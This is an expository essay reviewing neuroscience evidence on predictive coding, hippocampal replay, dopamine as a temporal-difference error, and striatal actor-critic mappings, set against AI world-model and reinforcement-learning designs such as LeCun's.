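Adaptation and prediction error would produce opposite results in a test called the global oddball. An animal sees the sequence x, x, x, Y repeatedly until the final Y is predictable, and then occasionally sees x, x, x, x instead. If adaptation drives the responses, neurons should respond strongly to the familiar Y, because it differs from the preceding stimuli, and weakly to the unexpected fourth x. If prediction error drives them, the unexpected x should produce the larger response.

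Westerberg, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical substrates of prediction in visual cortical spiking*, ran this test on mice and monkeys, recording individual neurons in many areas while the animals simply watched. Four results conflicted with standard predictive coding:

- Responses to the unexpected x appeared only in higher areas, and were absent from early and middle visual cortex.
- The predictable Y still produced the dominant response in more than half of all neurons, including in higher areas that should have anticipated it.
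- The researchers used optogenetics, a method that makes chosen cells sensitive to light, to study inhibitory neurons. They found no evidence that the cortex subtracts predictions from its input.
- The error signals had the signature of messages traveling down the hierarchy, whereas the theory has them traveling up.

An earlier version of the abstract, under the title *Stimulus history, not expectation, drives sensory prediction errors in mammalian cortex*, was more favorable to predictive coding. It reported that responses to the Y "largely followed" the theory's hypotheses. Adaptation is the better explanation for these responses, because the animals had learned to expect the Y. A response to a new stimulus after several repeats of another would look like a prediction error in an animal that had not learned to expect the change.

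A defender could reply that the animals had no reason to care about the sequence. This has some support in humans. In *Attention is required for canonical brain signature of prediction error*, Male and O'Shea (2023) concluded that an electrical response to unexpected changes in the angle of a visual pattern depends on attention. But Aizenbud and colleagues say that mismatch signals can occur even under anesthesia. And if the cortex handles all sensory input by predictive coding, it should not stop doing so when an animal is merely watching.

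The disagreement extends beyond one experiment. *Hierarchical interactions between sensory cortices defy predictive coding* (2026), a review, argues that signals within and between sensory areas don't pass as the theory predicts, and favors a different group of theories. In *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature*, Nejat, Maier and colleagues (2026) had ten language models score how far 31 studies agreed with three hypotheses, with positive scores meaning agreement. The idea that errors travel up the hierarchy scored 0.51 on average for simple oddballs like the Y, and about 0.16 less for global ones. The idea that prediction errors occur throughout the brain scored lowest, averaging 0.23 across both kinds of oddball. Most of this literature therefore favors the theory, and the study by Westerberg and colleagues was the clear outlier.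 But the 31 studies included theoretical papers that helped to create predictive coding, and their agreement with it is little evidence about neurons.

Aizenbud and colleagues have proposed a larger test in mice and primates, partly through OpenScope, a program that runs experiments for the research community. It would compare responses to broken sequences, sensory input that doesn't match the animal's movement, and omitted stimuli, to see whether they share a mechanism. Nobody has yet compared them systematically. If the three kinds of mismatch depend on different circuits, the idea that the whole cortex uses one algorithm could be wrong even if the results from running mice are right.

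### Signals about upcoming movement

A world model needs information about the agent's next action. If the brain has one, areas that predict sensory input should receive information about upcoming movement.

Such information is easy to find in mice. Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021), in *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex in a visual decision*, imaged activity across the upper surface of the cortex while mice responded to a picture by turning a wheel. Activity reached V1 about 47 milliseconds after the picture appeared and a frontal movement area at about 98 milliseconds. Activity in the first 100 milliseconds looked the same whether or not the mouse went on to move. Between 150 and 200 milliseconds, activity spread widely across both hemispheres, but only when the mouse went on to move, which it did at about 229 milliseconds. *A brain-wide map of neural activity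 during complex behaviour*, a later study that pooled recordings from many laboratories, also found that signals related to movement were especially widespread.

Rao and colleagues interpret the early signals as copies of motor commands, which allow sensory areas to prepare for the results of an action. This interpretation would fit a world model well, but the recordings show only that the cortex carries information about the movement. To predict the movement's result, a neuron must represent what the animal will see or feel afterward. General arousal before an action could also produce some of the same activity. The experiments in which running controls the scene are more informative about prediction, because they change the result of a movement without changing the movement.

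### Replay as imagined experience

The hippocampus provides the closest parallel to an agent practicing in its head. It contains place cells, each of which fires when a rat is in a particular location. When the rat rests or pauses in a maze, its place cells often fire in a rapid sequence, called replay, that traces a path through the maze.

Rao and colleagues suggest that replay could train the cortex on new combinations of remembered experience, and cite two experiments with rats. In *Hippocampal replay is not a simple function of experience* (2010), Gupta and colleagues used a maze with two routes. The rats replayed one route even when they had been running the other for more than ten minutes, and some replayed sequences traced paths the rats had never taken. In *Hippocampal place-cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals* (2013), Pfeiffer and Foster recorded rats in an open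 arena. Before a rat set off for a known goal, its place cells tended to trace a path from its location to the goal, and this path predicted where the rat went next, even when it had not made that journey before.

The replayed paths that the rat never took matter most for the comparison with AI. If the brain replayed only past journeys, its replay would resemble DDPG's replay buffer, which needs no world model. To produce a path the rat has never followed, the brain must combine what it knows about different parts of the maze, as Sutton's Dyna agents could do with their learned model.

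The recordings don't show how the rat uses these sequences. A sequence in the hippocampus might train a critic and an actor, as Dyna's imagined steps do, help the rat choose its next move, or strengthen a memory. Showing that a sequence predicts the rat's next path is not enough to distinguish these possibilities, because a decision made elsewhere in the brain could produce both the sequence and the path. A stronger test would be to change the content of replay and check whether the rat's later choices change to match.

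### Does the brain learn adversarially?

For the brain to work like Dargazany's design, some part of it would have to learn to tell real sensory activity from activity the brain generated itself. That part's judgments would also have to train the part that generated the activity.

Samuel Gershman explored this possibility in *The Generative Adversarial Brain* (2019). He argued that adversarial learning would spare the brain some difficult probability calculations, since a generator only has to produce convincing samples, not calculate how probable they are. He also suggested that failures in such a system might help explain delusions. People need some way to tell perception from imagination, and they sometimes get it wrong, but a brain could check whether an image came from the eyes without using the answer to improve its imagination.

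*Learning cortical representations through perturbed and adversarial dreaming* (Deperrois et al., 2022) presents a network trained in three phases. While "awake", it learned from images. In a phase that stood for non-REM sleep, it replayed altered versions of stored experiences. In a phase that stood for REM sleep, when people have their most vivid dreams, it combined memories into new images and trained adversarially on them. The adversarial phase helped the network learn categories of objects, and the replay phase made what it had learned more robust.

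Neither proposal has direct neural support. Gershman's paper is a theoretical argument that draws on existing findings, and Deperrois and colleagues tested a computer model on standard sets of images. Their result shows that adversarial dreaming could be useful, which is a reason to look for it in sleeping animals. To get direct evidence, researchers would need to find neurons that distinguish real from generated activity, and show that the same signal changes two sets of synapses in opposite directions, so that one gets better at detecting generated activity and the other at producing activity that passes for real. Finding ordinary prediction-error neurons would not be enough, because predictive coding also predicts them and involves no such opposition.

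### Why prediction does not pick out one architecture

Even if further experiments confirm that the brain learns by predicting its inputs, that would be a weak reason to favor a world model joined to an actor and a critic, because many systems that need neither an actor nor a critic learn the same way. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), which Rao and colleagues call a form of predictive coding. Variational autoencoders learn by reconstructing their inputs.

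Much simpler biological systems also use prediction. Jiang and Rao describe cells in the retina as sending the difference between the light at one point and the light predicted from its surroundings. According to the theory, these cells should average over a wider area when the signal is noisy, and researchers found this effect in the eye of a fly. This kind of prediction is presumably not enough for general intelligence, since a fly's eye uses it too.

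Finding prediction in a network also does not show that the network was trained to predict. *Prediction emerges in RNNs trained for perception* (2026) reports prediction in recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves, after training for perception. A prediction signal in the cortex might likewise be a by-product of learning to do something else.

Rao and colleagues want to give today's large AI models actions, a hierarchy of reusable parts, and a memory for individual events. So their case for a brain-like design depends on what the brain has besides prediction.

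Engineers would learn more from a more specific match. If the cortex had separate neurons for errors, subtracted its predictions from its input, and sent the errors upward, it would differ from a language model in specific ways that engineers could copy. Westerberg and colleagues looked for the subtraction and the upward-moving errors and found neither.

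## The critic: does dopamine carry a temporal-difference error?

Many neuroscientists think dopamine neurons send a signal much like the TD error that trains an actor and a critic. This is the strongest link between reinforcement learning and the brain, partly because the TD formula predicts when the neurons should fire and when they should go quiet.

### How the error moves from the reward to the cue

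Suppose a monkey sees a light, waits a moment, and then receives juice worth 8. The critic stores one value for the light and another for the wait, and both start at 0. After each step, it adds half of the TD error to the value of the state the monkey has just left. Setting γ to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple. The light comes on at random times, so the monkey can't predict it, and the value of the time between trials stays at 0.

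On the first trial, the juice produces an error of 8, which raises the value of the wait to 4. On the second trial, the move from the light, worth 0, to the wait, worth 4, produces an error of 4, which raises the value of the light to 2. The juice then produces an error of 8 − 4 = 4, which raises the value of the wait to 6. On the third trial, the light produces an error for the first time, because the monkey moves from a state worth 0 to one worth 2.

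| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the wait begins | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| After many trials | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, no juice | 8 | 0 | −8 |

The errors on each rewarded trial add up to 8, so learning moves the error earlier without shrinking it. If γ were 0.9, the error at the light would settle at about 6.5. If no juice arrives after long training, the critic predicts 8 but the reward is 0, so the error is −8.

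### The match with dopamine neurons

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared TD errors with recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey got juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and received no juice, the neurons fired well below their resting rate when the juice should have come. The first row of the table and the last two show the same pattern.

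Only 55 to 80% of the recorded dopamine neurons responded in these ways. The neurons also responded to new stimuli that had nothing to do with reward, although these responses usually faded after a few presentations. To make the model's dip occur at the right moment, Schultz and colleagues had to assume that the light produced a separate signal, with its own adjustable weight, for every time step after it came on. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain keeps track of such intervals.

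The review *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes the basic result as probably "one of the most replicated findings in all of neuroscience", with support from several species, tasks and recording methods. It also stresses how much dopamine neurons differ from one another. The pattern is clearest in neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, to the nucleus accumbens, in the lower part of the striatum. Many neurons that project elsewhere don't show it.

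*Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* (Murray, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from two monkeys. The researchers measured dopamine at 37 sites in the upper striatum while the monkeys moved their eyes to targets for large or small rewards. Dopamine followed the reward prediction error at 22 of the sites. At many sites it was also higher during long stretches in which a monkey was performing well, and this remained true in 65 of 69 recordings after the researchers removed the part that prediction error could explain. Dopamine was more closely related to how well the monkey was about to perform than to how well it had just performed. TD learning gives no reason to expect this, so the same dopamine release seems to carry information about motivation as well.

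### Does the signal cause learning?

Dopamine neurons could track prediction errors without causing learning. *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether dopamine causes learning by using an effect called blocking. If a rat already knows that a tone predicts sugar water, and a visual cue is then added to the tone, the rat learns little about the visual cue. The TD explanation is that the tone already predicts the sugar water, so the sugar water produces no error to learn from.

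The researchers created an artificial error by using optogenetics to activate dopamine neurons just as the rats received the expected sugar. One control group received the same light pulses but lacked the light-sensitive protein in its dopamine neurons. The other had the protein but received the pulses between trials. When the visual cue later appeared alone, the rats stimulated during sugar delivery spent more time at the sugar port on the first trial than either control group. The effect was brief, and over all three test trials the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

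In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the sugar with plain water. The control rats soon responded less to the cue, but rats that received dopamine-neuron stimulation along with the water largely kept responding. A day later, without stimulation, these rats still reached the port sooner than the controls, although they spent no more time there. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, other researchers have shown the reverse effect, that briefly inhibiting dopamine neurons can mimic a negative prediction error.

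Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the stimulation had only made the sugar more enjoyable. They stimulated rats drinking one of two equally liked flavors, and the rats' preference did not change. A burst of dopamine at the time of a reward can therefore cause learning about the cue that preceded the reward.

What the rats learned is less certain. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which stimulating dopamine neurons led rats to associate a cue with whatever followed it, without giving the cue any value of its own. So in the blocking experiment, a rat might go to the port because the visual cue makes it think of sugar, not because the cue itself has become valuable. A TD critic stores only values, so it could not learn to associate the cue with sugar.

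### A circuit that subtracts

For dopamine neurons to send a TD error, something has to calculate how much the predicted reward has changed from one moment to the next. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) looked for this calculation in mice by studying D1 neurons, cells in the striatum that influence dopamine neurons both directly and through other cells.

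The researchers stimulated D1 neurons in the nucleus accumbens in seven patterns, including steady trains of pulses and ramps that rose or fell. If the activity of these neurons represents value, the TD formula predicts a burst of dopamine when the stimulation starts and a dip when it stops. It also predicts that dopamine will stay below its resting level during constant stimulation. For example, if the value stays at 10, γ is 0.9, and no reward arrives, the error at every step is 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. If the circuit responded only to change, dopamine would return to its resting level instead.

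Dopamine behaved as the formula predicts in all three respects, and it stayed further below its resting level when the steady stimulation was stronger. Campbell and colleagues described the process as a two-phase filter that adds the most recent D1 activity and subtracts slightly older activity. A model with one such subtraction explained 81% of the variation in dopamine release in data not used to fit it. A model without the subtraction did worse, and further subtractions did not help. The fit was also substantially worse with γ fixed at 1.

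The balance between the filter's positive and negative phases gives an estimate of the discount factor γ, which was 0.53 per second in single dopamine neurons. Two earlier studies estimated it at 0.56 and about 0.9. At 0.9 per second, a reward ten seconds away keeps about 35% of its value, but at 0.53 it keeps less than 0.2%. Different neurons may have different discount factors, so a single number might not describe the animal's behavior.

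Another experiment tested whether the circuit could learn. Mice smelled an odor and then, instead of a reward, received stimulation of the dopamine fibers in the nucleus accumbens. Over days of training, dopamine began to rise at the odor and to dip when the expected stimulation did not come. The D1 neurons also responded more strongly to the odor, as they should if they store value. However, the dopamine changes were only about 5% of the response to unexpected water. They may have been small because the stimulation was weak and affected only one side of the brain, but the stimulation may also have lacked something that normally accompanies a real reward.

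These experiments show that the circuit can calculate a temporal difference from the activity of D1 neurons, but not whether that activity represents value when an animal is behaving normally. The best evidence that it does comes from mice trained with real water. When Campbell and colleagues silenced the nucleus accumbens with a drug, the dopamine response to predicted water rose sharply, the response to the odor that predicted it fell, and the response to unpredicted water stayed the same. Removing the brain's expectation of reward should have these effects.

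### Distributional reinforcement learning

TD learning came from research on animals, but distributional reinforcement learning came from AI researchers, who developed it before anyone looked for it in dopamine neurons. A distributional critic learns how likely each possible future reward is, instead of only the average that an ordinary critic learns. This improves the performance of artificial agents.

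Suppose a cue leads to 2 drops of juice half the time and 10 drops the other half. An ordinary critic settles on a value of 6. An optimistic channel that learns three times as fast from positive errors as from negative ones settles at 8, where the upward and downward adjustments balance: 3 × (10 − 8) = 8 − 2. A pessimistic channel with the opposite bias settles at 4. If the monkey receives 7 drops, the errors are −1 in the optimistic channel, 1 in the ordinary one and 3 in the pessimistic one. Together, the three values give some idea of how widely the rewards vary, which the average alone does not.

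In 2020, Will Dabney and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons differ from one another in this way. According to the summary in *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, neurons differ in how large a reward must be before their response switches from negative to positive, and in how strongly they respond to positive errors compared with negative ones. The two differences are correlated, as the theory predicts, and researchers can estimate the distribution of rewards from the neurons' responses. Schultz and colleagues had described the responses of dopamine neurons as relatively homogeneous, so the AI algorithm led researchers to a pattern that the older theory gave them no reason to look for.

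*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* extends the idea beyond dopamine, reporting a similar pattern in single neurons of the primate anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal area. It also reports that, as predicted, neurons differ in how fast they learn from positive and negative errors. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* describes how the striatum might store both high and low estimates of the same reward, since its D1 neurons learn mainly from positive errors and its D2 neurons mainly from negative ones.

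This is good evidence that part of the brain's reward system resembles a modern AI method, but the resemblance may have a simpler explanation. The paper on normalized reinforcement learning proposes that the asymmetries arise because individual neurons scale rewards differently, so they could be a side effect of how neurons handle large and small rewards. Stronger evidence would be that animals make different choices when researchers disturb the brain's estimate of the distribution without changing the average.

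### Ramps, and how far the TD account can stretch

Dudhabhate and Costa separate findings that TD learning can accommodate from those that seem to need a different theory. Their clearest example of the first kind is a 2013 finding that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. According to the table, there should be no error during the approach.

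Defenders reply that the animal's estimates of value may rise very steeply near the goal. If four successive places on the way to the reward have values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and γ is 0.9, the errors between them are 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2, which form a ramp. But TD learning should gradually correct these values until the errors disappear, so the explanation also needs a reason why the animal's estimates stay wrong.

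### Learning rates and the time between rewards

A more serious challenge concerns how fast animals learn. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught mice that a short tone predicts sugar water. One group waited about 60 seconds between trials and had 50 trials a day, and another waited about 600 seconds and had 6. The first group began licking in response to the tone after 94 trials on average, and the second after about 9. A dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second. Over the same amount of training time, the first group therefore received about ten times as many rewards but learned no faster.

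A TD learner with a fixed learning rate would need roughly the same number of trials in both groups, and so about ten times as long in the second. Several other explanations also failed:

- Mice that had only six trials a day, but 60 seconds apart, learned as slowly as the first group. Leaving them in the apparatus for another 55 minutes afterward did not help.
- Playing other tones during the long waits did not slow learning.
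- When only half of the tones led to sugar, the time between rewards doubled but the time between tones did not. These mice needed about 45 rewards instead of 94, which suggests that the time between rewards is what matters.

The rule held for waits of 30 to 600 seconds but failed at an hour, when mice needed 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3.

Burke and colleagues tried to reproduce these results with a version of TD learning in which the time between trials can acquire value, but none of the settings they tried worked. Setting the learning rate in proportion to the time between rewards came closer, but they object that nothing in TD learning explains why the rate should follow this rule. A defender could answer that the TD formula doesn't specify the learning rate. On this view, the experiment shows how much the brain learns from each error, and dopamine could still carry the error.

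That answer does not explain another of their results. In the table, the value of the wait rises before the value of the light. If the juice failed to arrive on trial 2, the error would be −4, although the light would not yet produce any error. The dip should therefore appear no later than the response to the cue. In mice that received sugar after half of the tones, the response to the tone appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials, but the dip took about 107. Measurement difficulties are unlikely to explain the whole delay. Dips are often smaller than bursts and harder to measure, but the response to the tone had reached 95% of its final size before the dip reached half of its own. The simple version of TD learning does not predict this delay, but TD learning could accommodate it if animals learn that the cue predicts a reward before they learn when the reward will arrive.

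### Dopamine as a signal about causes

Burke's group favors a different theory, which Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed in 2022. In TD learning, an animal learns to look forward from a cue to a reward. In the causal-association model, it looks back from the reward and learns which cues tend to come before it. It then works out how often the reward follows the cue using Bayes' rule:

p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

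Suppose a tone comes before 90% of rewards, but there are three times as many tones as rewards. The chance that a reward follows a tone is then 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. In this model, dopamine controls when the animal learns about causes and does not carry a TD error.

The model explains why the time between rewards matters. The animal updates p(cue | reward) only when it receives a reward, but updates the overall rates of cues and rewards continuously. For the formula to work in a changing world, both kinds of estimate must cover the same period of past experience. If rewards come ten times less often, each one must count ten times as much. Jeong and colleagues had also found that the dopamine response to a reward grows early in training, and Burke and colleagues found the same. In the table, the error at the juice only shrinks. Mice new to the apparatus may take time to recognize the sugar water,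 which would make the growing response less damaging to the TD account.

One test of the two theories is to teach an animal that a cue predicts a reward and then add extra rewards without that cue. In the causal model, the animal looks back from rewards and finds that the cue came before a smaller share of them, whether or not another cue announces the extra ones. TD learning predicts that unannounced rewards weaken the response to the cue more, because they raise the value of the background and so reduce what the cue adds. Qian and colleagues found this and took it as evidence against the causal model. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that an animal may treat two cues for the same reward as nearly the same cue, so announced rewards would still support the original association. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the causal model harder to test unless researchers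 measure how similar the cues seem to the animal.

The causal model currently better explains the time between rewards. However, the strongest evidence for it comes from the group that proposed it, and it does not yet explain why Campbell's circuit appears to calculate a discounted difference.

### Errors about actions

Other experiments have found dopamine signals that are prediction errors but are unrelated to reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go to a left or right port depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or low. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum responded to movements toward the side of the body opposite the recording site, and the sound and the reward had little effect on it.

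The dopamine response behaved like an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicts that action. If a mouse goes left after low tones 60% of the time, going left produces an error of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Once it goes left 95% of the time, the error is 0.05. The response likewise shrank as the mice learned, and changes in how they moved did not account for this. The response grew again when white noise replaced the familiar tones, even though the mice made the same movement. Making the reward larger or smaller than expected had no significant effect.

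Stimulating dopamine in this area as the mice chose a port made them more likely to repeat that choice on later trials, but did not affect the choice they were already making. Stimulating it when they learned the outcome had no effect. The signal therefore seems to reinforce whichever choice the mice made, whether or not it was rewarded.

Learning from action prediction errors alone does not teach an agent to get rewards. In a computer model by Greenstreet and colleagues, an agent trained only on these errors kept choosing at random because it had only random choices to repeat. When this kind of learning was added to an actor and critic trained on reward prediction errors, the agent learned faster than with the actor and critic alone. The actor and critic first found the right choices, and learning from action prediction errors then turned them into habits. This account keeps the TD error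 but would give the brain a second teaching signal, which an ordinary actor-critic agent lacks.

### Errors about neutral cues

Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found errors without value in the nucleus accumbens too. This counts against the defence that the nucleus accumbens handles reward and other areas, such as the tail of the striatum, handle everything else. They exposed 14 rats to pairs of neutral cues, in which A always came before B and C always came before D, with no food after either pair. Dopamine rose at every cue at first, but the responses to B and D, which the rats could predict, faded faster than the responses to A and C.

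Familiarity alone would not explain this, and two further experiments confirmed that the order of the cues mattered. When the researchers reversed the pairs so that B and D came first, the responses to them returned at once. When they swapped the second cues, so that A led to D and C led to B, dopamine rose again, though more slowly. The rats had evidently learned which cue to expect, not just that some cue was coming. When food later followed B, the same sites showed ordinary reward prediction errors.

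Some newer versions of TD learning give dopamine neurons several channels, each with its own reward prediction error. These can explain why neurons respond when one flavor replaces another of equal value, but they still need some reward. Costa and colleagues argue against the possible defense that new cues are rewarding for the information they carry. If they were, the responses to A and C should have grown during training, but they shrank.

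A more promising extension applies the TD formula to things other than reward. In the successor representation, an agent predicts how often it will soon encounter each state and learns from the error in each prediction. An unexpected B would then produce an error even if it had no value. Such a signal would help the brain build a world model as well as a critic.

In the final test, rats that had learned that A leads to B, and B to food, went to the food port more during A than during C. But in rats with normally working brains, the dopamine responses to A and C were about the same. If dopamine carried a complete error about what the rats had inferred, the response to A should have been larger. An earlier study of dopamine neurons' firing had found this difference, so neuron firing and dopamine release may not always match.

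### What a confirmed TD signal would show

The evidence best supports a modest version of the hypothesis, in which some dopamine neurons, especially those that project to the nucleus accumbens, carry something close to a TD error about reward, mixed with other signals. If later experiments confirm this, the resemblance claim will be right about one part of the design, the signal that trains the critic. The match would be between algorithms, which is much more specific than saying that brains and machines both learn from reward. It would not show that the brain has a separate actor, or that its critic learns from imagined experience.

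Even if dopamine matched the TD error perfectly, that would be little evidence that the design is sufficient for AGI. Most of the evidence for the match comes from mice and rats, which have the signal but cannot do most of the intellectual tasks that people can. Dudhabhate and Costa point out that TD learning has also trained programs to play backgammon and chess at master level, but skill at a board game doesn't make a program generally intelligent.

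A TD error doesn't guarantee safety either, because it measures only whether things are going better or worse than expected, and "better" means whatever the system treats as reward. Schultz and colleagues describe rats that press a bar to stimulate certain pathways in their brains, often choosing this over food and sex. They also note that cocaine and amphetamine are addictive partly because they prolong the effects of dopamine. An animal with a working critic can still learn to pursue something that harms it, and a machine with the same kind of critic could too.

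## The actor: how brain areas are matched to parts, and why the matchings disagree

Dopamine recordings alone can't show which parts of the brain act as the critic and the actor. The most common proposal places both in the striatum, with the critic in the lower (ventral) part, which includes the nucleus accumbens, and the actor in the upper (dorsal) part.

### Ventral critic, dorsal actor

*Tamping Ramping* (Lloyd and Dayan, 2015) notes that this proposal fits a known division in the striatum. The ventral part has a role in reward and motivation, and the dorsal part has a role in controlling movement and thought. This resemblance is broad enough to fit many other designs, so the proposal needs more specific tests.

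John O'Doherty and colleagues ran an experiment in 2004 using functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In one version of their task, people chose between pictures to get fruit juice. In the other, a computer chose, and people only reported its choice. A critic could learn to predict the juice in both versions, but an actor could learn which picture to choose only in the first. Activity in the ventral striatum followed the reward prediction error in both versions, while activity in the dorsal striatum followed it only when people made the choices themselves.

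*Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain mediate learning* (Colas, Pauli and colleagues, 2017) points out a weakness in using passive tasks to find the critic. The brain might have one system for predicting rewards it can't influence and another for learning from its own choices, in which case a passive task would reveal nothing about how the brain learns to act.

They also tested an alternative to the actor-critic design, the Q-learner, which learns from the values of actions instead of states. Suppose going left leads to a state worth 8, going right leads to a state worth 2, and a person goes left three times out of four. With no discounting and no reward on the way, a critic's value for the starting point is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5. If the person then goes right, the critic's error is 2 − 6.5 = −4.5. A Q-learner's value for going right is already 2, so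 its error is 0.

State values and action values usually rise and fall together, so their prediction errors are hard to tell apart in a brain scan. Colas and colleagues separated them by using some trials in which people made a choice and others in which they only watched. Both kinds of trial led to the same two pictures, which predicted money with different probabilities. People therefore had to learn the value of some states that offered no actions.

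The analysis left out four of the 39 participants, whose choices took no account of the results. In the other 35, the critic's kind of error appeared in the substantia nigra, a midbrain area that contains many dopamine neurons. This supports the actor-critic account. But the researchers had expected to find the critic's errors in the ventral striatum and the Q-learner's in the dorsal striatum, and they found both kinds in both parts. The model that best fitted people's choices, out of 22 candidates, was also a mixture, combining an actor, a critic and a Q-learner.

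An actor-critic agent is therefore at best a partial description of the human striatum. Recordings from animals are also inconclusive. According to Colas and colleagues, a study of dopamine neurons in monkeys supported action values, and one in rats was consistent with both accounts.

### Striosomes and matrix

In an older proposal, from 1995, James Houk and colleagues divided the striatum differently. They suggested that its irregular patches, called striosomes, are the critic and that the surrounding tissue, the matrix, is the actor. The matrix makes up about 85% of the striatum.

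Fujiyama, Takahashi and Karube (2015) review the anatomy in *Morphological elucidation of basal ganglia circuits contributing reward prediction*, and much of it fits the matching of striosomes to the critic and matrix to the actor. The striosomes get their cortical input mainly from areas concerned with emotion and value, while the matrix gets input from much of the cortex, including areas that control movement. Some striosome neurons connect directly to the part of the midbrain that contains dopamine neurons. A critic needs a connection like this because its estimates are part of the TD error. Every dopamine neuron that the researchers traced reached both striosomes and matrix, and an actor-critic agent likewise uses one error to train both parts.

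When other researchers used light to activate neurons in the striatum, this affected dopamine neurons very weakly and nearby inhibitory neurons much more strongly. The critic's estimates might still reach the dopamine neurons indirectly, but the simple version of the circuit, in which they travel directly, would be wrong.

The two proposals also conflict. Striosomes occur in the dorsal striatum too, so the same cell could belong to the critic in Houk's scheme and to the actor in the ventral-dorsal scheme. Brain scans can't easily show which is right. Colas and colleagues measured activity in cubes 1.5 millimeters wide, and one cube could contain both striosomes and matrix. This may partly explain why they found both kinds of error in the same places.

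### Choosing with and without a model

The actor may consist of several systems. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and an experimenter then makes the food unappealing by pairing it with illness. The rat gets another chance to press, but no food arrives, so it can't learn anything from the result. If the rat uses model-based choice, it predicts what the lever leads to and should stop pressing, because it no longer wants the food. Under model-free choice, or habit, it relies on a stored value for pressing and should carry on, because nothing has changed that value.

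*Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures* (Khamassi and Humphries, 2012) reviews experiments in which researchers damaged parts of the dorsal striatum in rats. Rats normally form habits after long training. Rats with damage to the outer part instead keep responding to changes in the value of the food they are working for. Rats with damage to the rear of the inner part act out of habit from the start. Damage to the front of the inner part has neither effect. This evidence is stronger than evidence from brain scans because it shows what rats can't do without each area. It suggests that the dorsal striatum contains at least two actors, one of which uses a world model. Khamassi and Humphries propose that the ventral striatum contains two critics, one for each actor.

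The best-known evidence that people mix the two kinds of choice comes from the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. A person first chooses between two options, A and B. A leads to one pair of pictures, X, 70% of the time and to another pair, Y, 30% of the time. For B, these odds are reversed. The person then picks a picture from the pair and either wins money or doesn't. The chance of winning with each picture drifts slowly, so people have to keep learning.

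Trials that take the rare route distinguish model-free from model-based learning. Suppose a person chooses A, reaches Y by the rare route, and wins. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because A led to a win. A model-based learner now values Y more, and B is more likely to lead there. If the win raises the value of Y from 0.5 to 0.6 and X stays at 0.5, A is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57. The model-based learner therefore switches to B. After a loss on the rare route, the model-free learner tends to switch and the model-based learner tends to stay.

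People used both model-based and model-free learning. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but less so if the win had come by the rare route. The prediction error in the ventral striatum also reflected both kinds of value. If the critic is in the ventral striatum, it seems to use a world model, so the brain may not fully separate its model-based and model-free systems.

Later researchers showed that the same choices can have other explanations. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan pointed out in 2015 that a learner with no world model can pick up a rule such as "after a win at Y, choose B", and its choices then look like planning although it is following a habit. Conversely, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare argued in 2020 that a person who plans with a mistaken idea of how the task works can look partly model-free. When they explained the task more thoroughly,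 people's choices became almost entirely model-based.

People can plan, but these criticisms leave it uncertain how much they do so in any given task. The rat experiments, which don't depend on the two-step task, also support a distinction between the two kinds of choice. An AI agent with both a world model and a fast policy is like the brain in that respect.

### How LeCun's design runs

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes an agent with a world model, a critic and an actor. When it faces an unfamiliar problem, it plans as follows:

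1. A perception module summarizes the present state of the world.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. A cost module scores how bad each predicted state is and adds up the scores.
5. The actor adjusts the sequence to lower the total, and steps 3 and 4 run again until the plan is good enough.
6. The agent carries out the first action or first few actions, observes the result, and plans again.

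A baker working this way would imagine a loaf after half an hour in a very hot oven, see that it would burn, and lower the imagined heat before lighting the fire.

The cost module has two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic. The intrinsic cost is fixed in advance and measures immediate discomfort, such as a robot's low battery or an overloaded joint. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost from remembered states and what followed them, so the agent can consider distant results without simulating every step.

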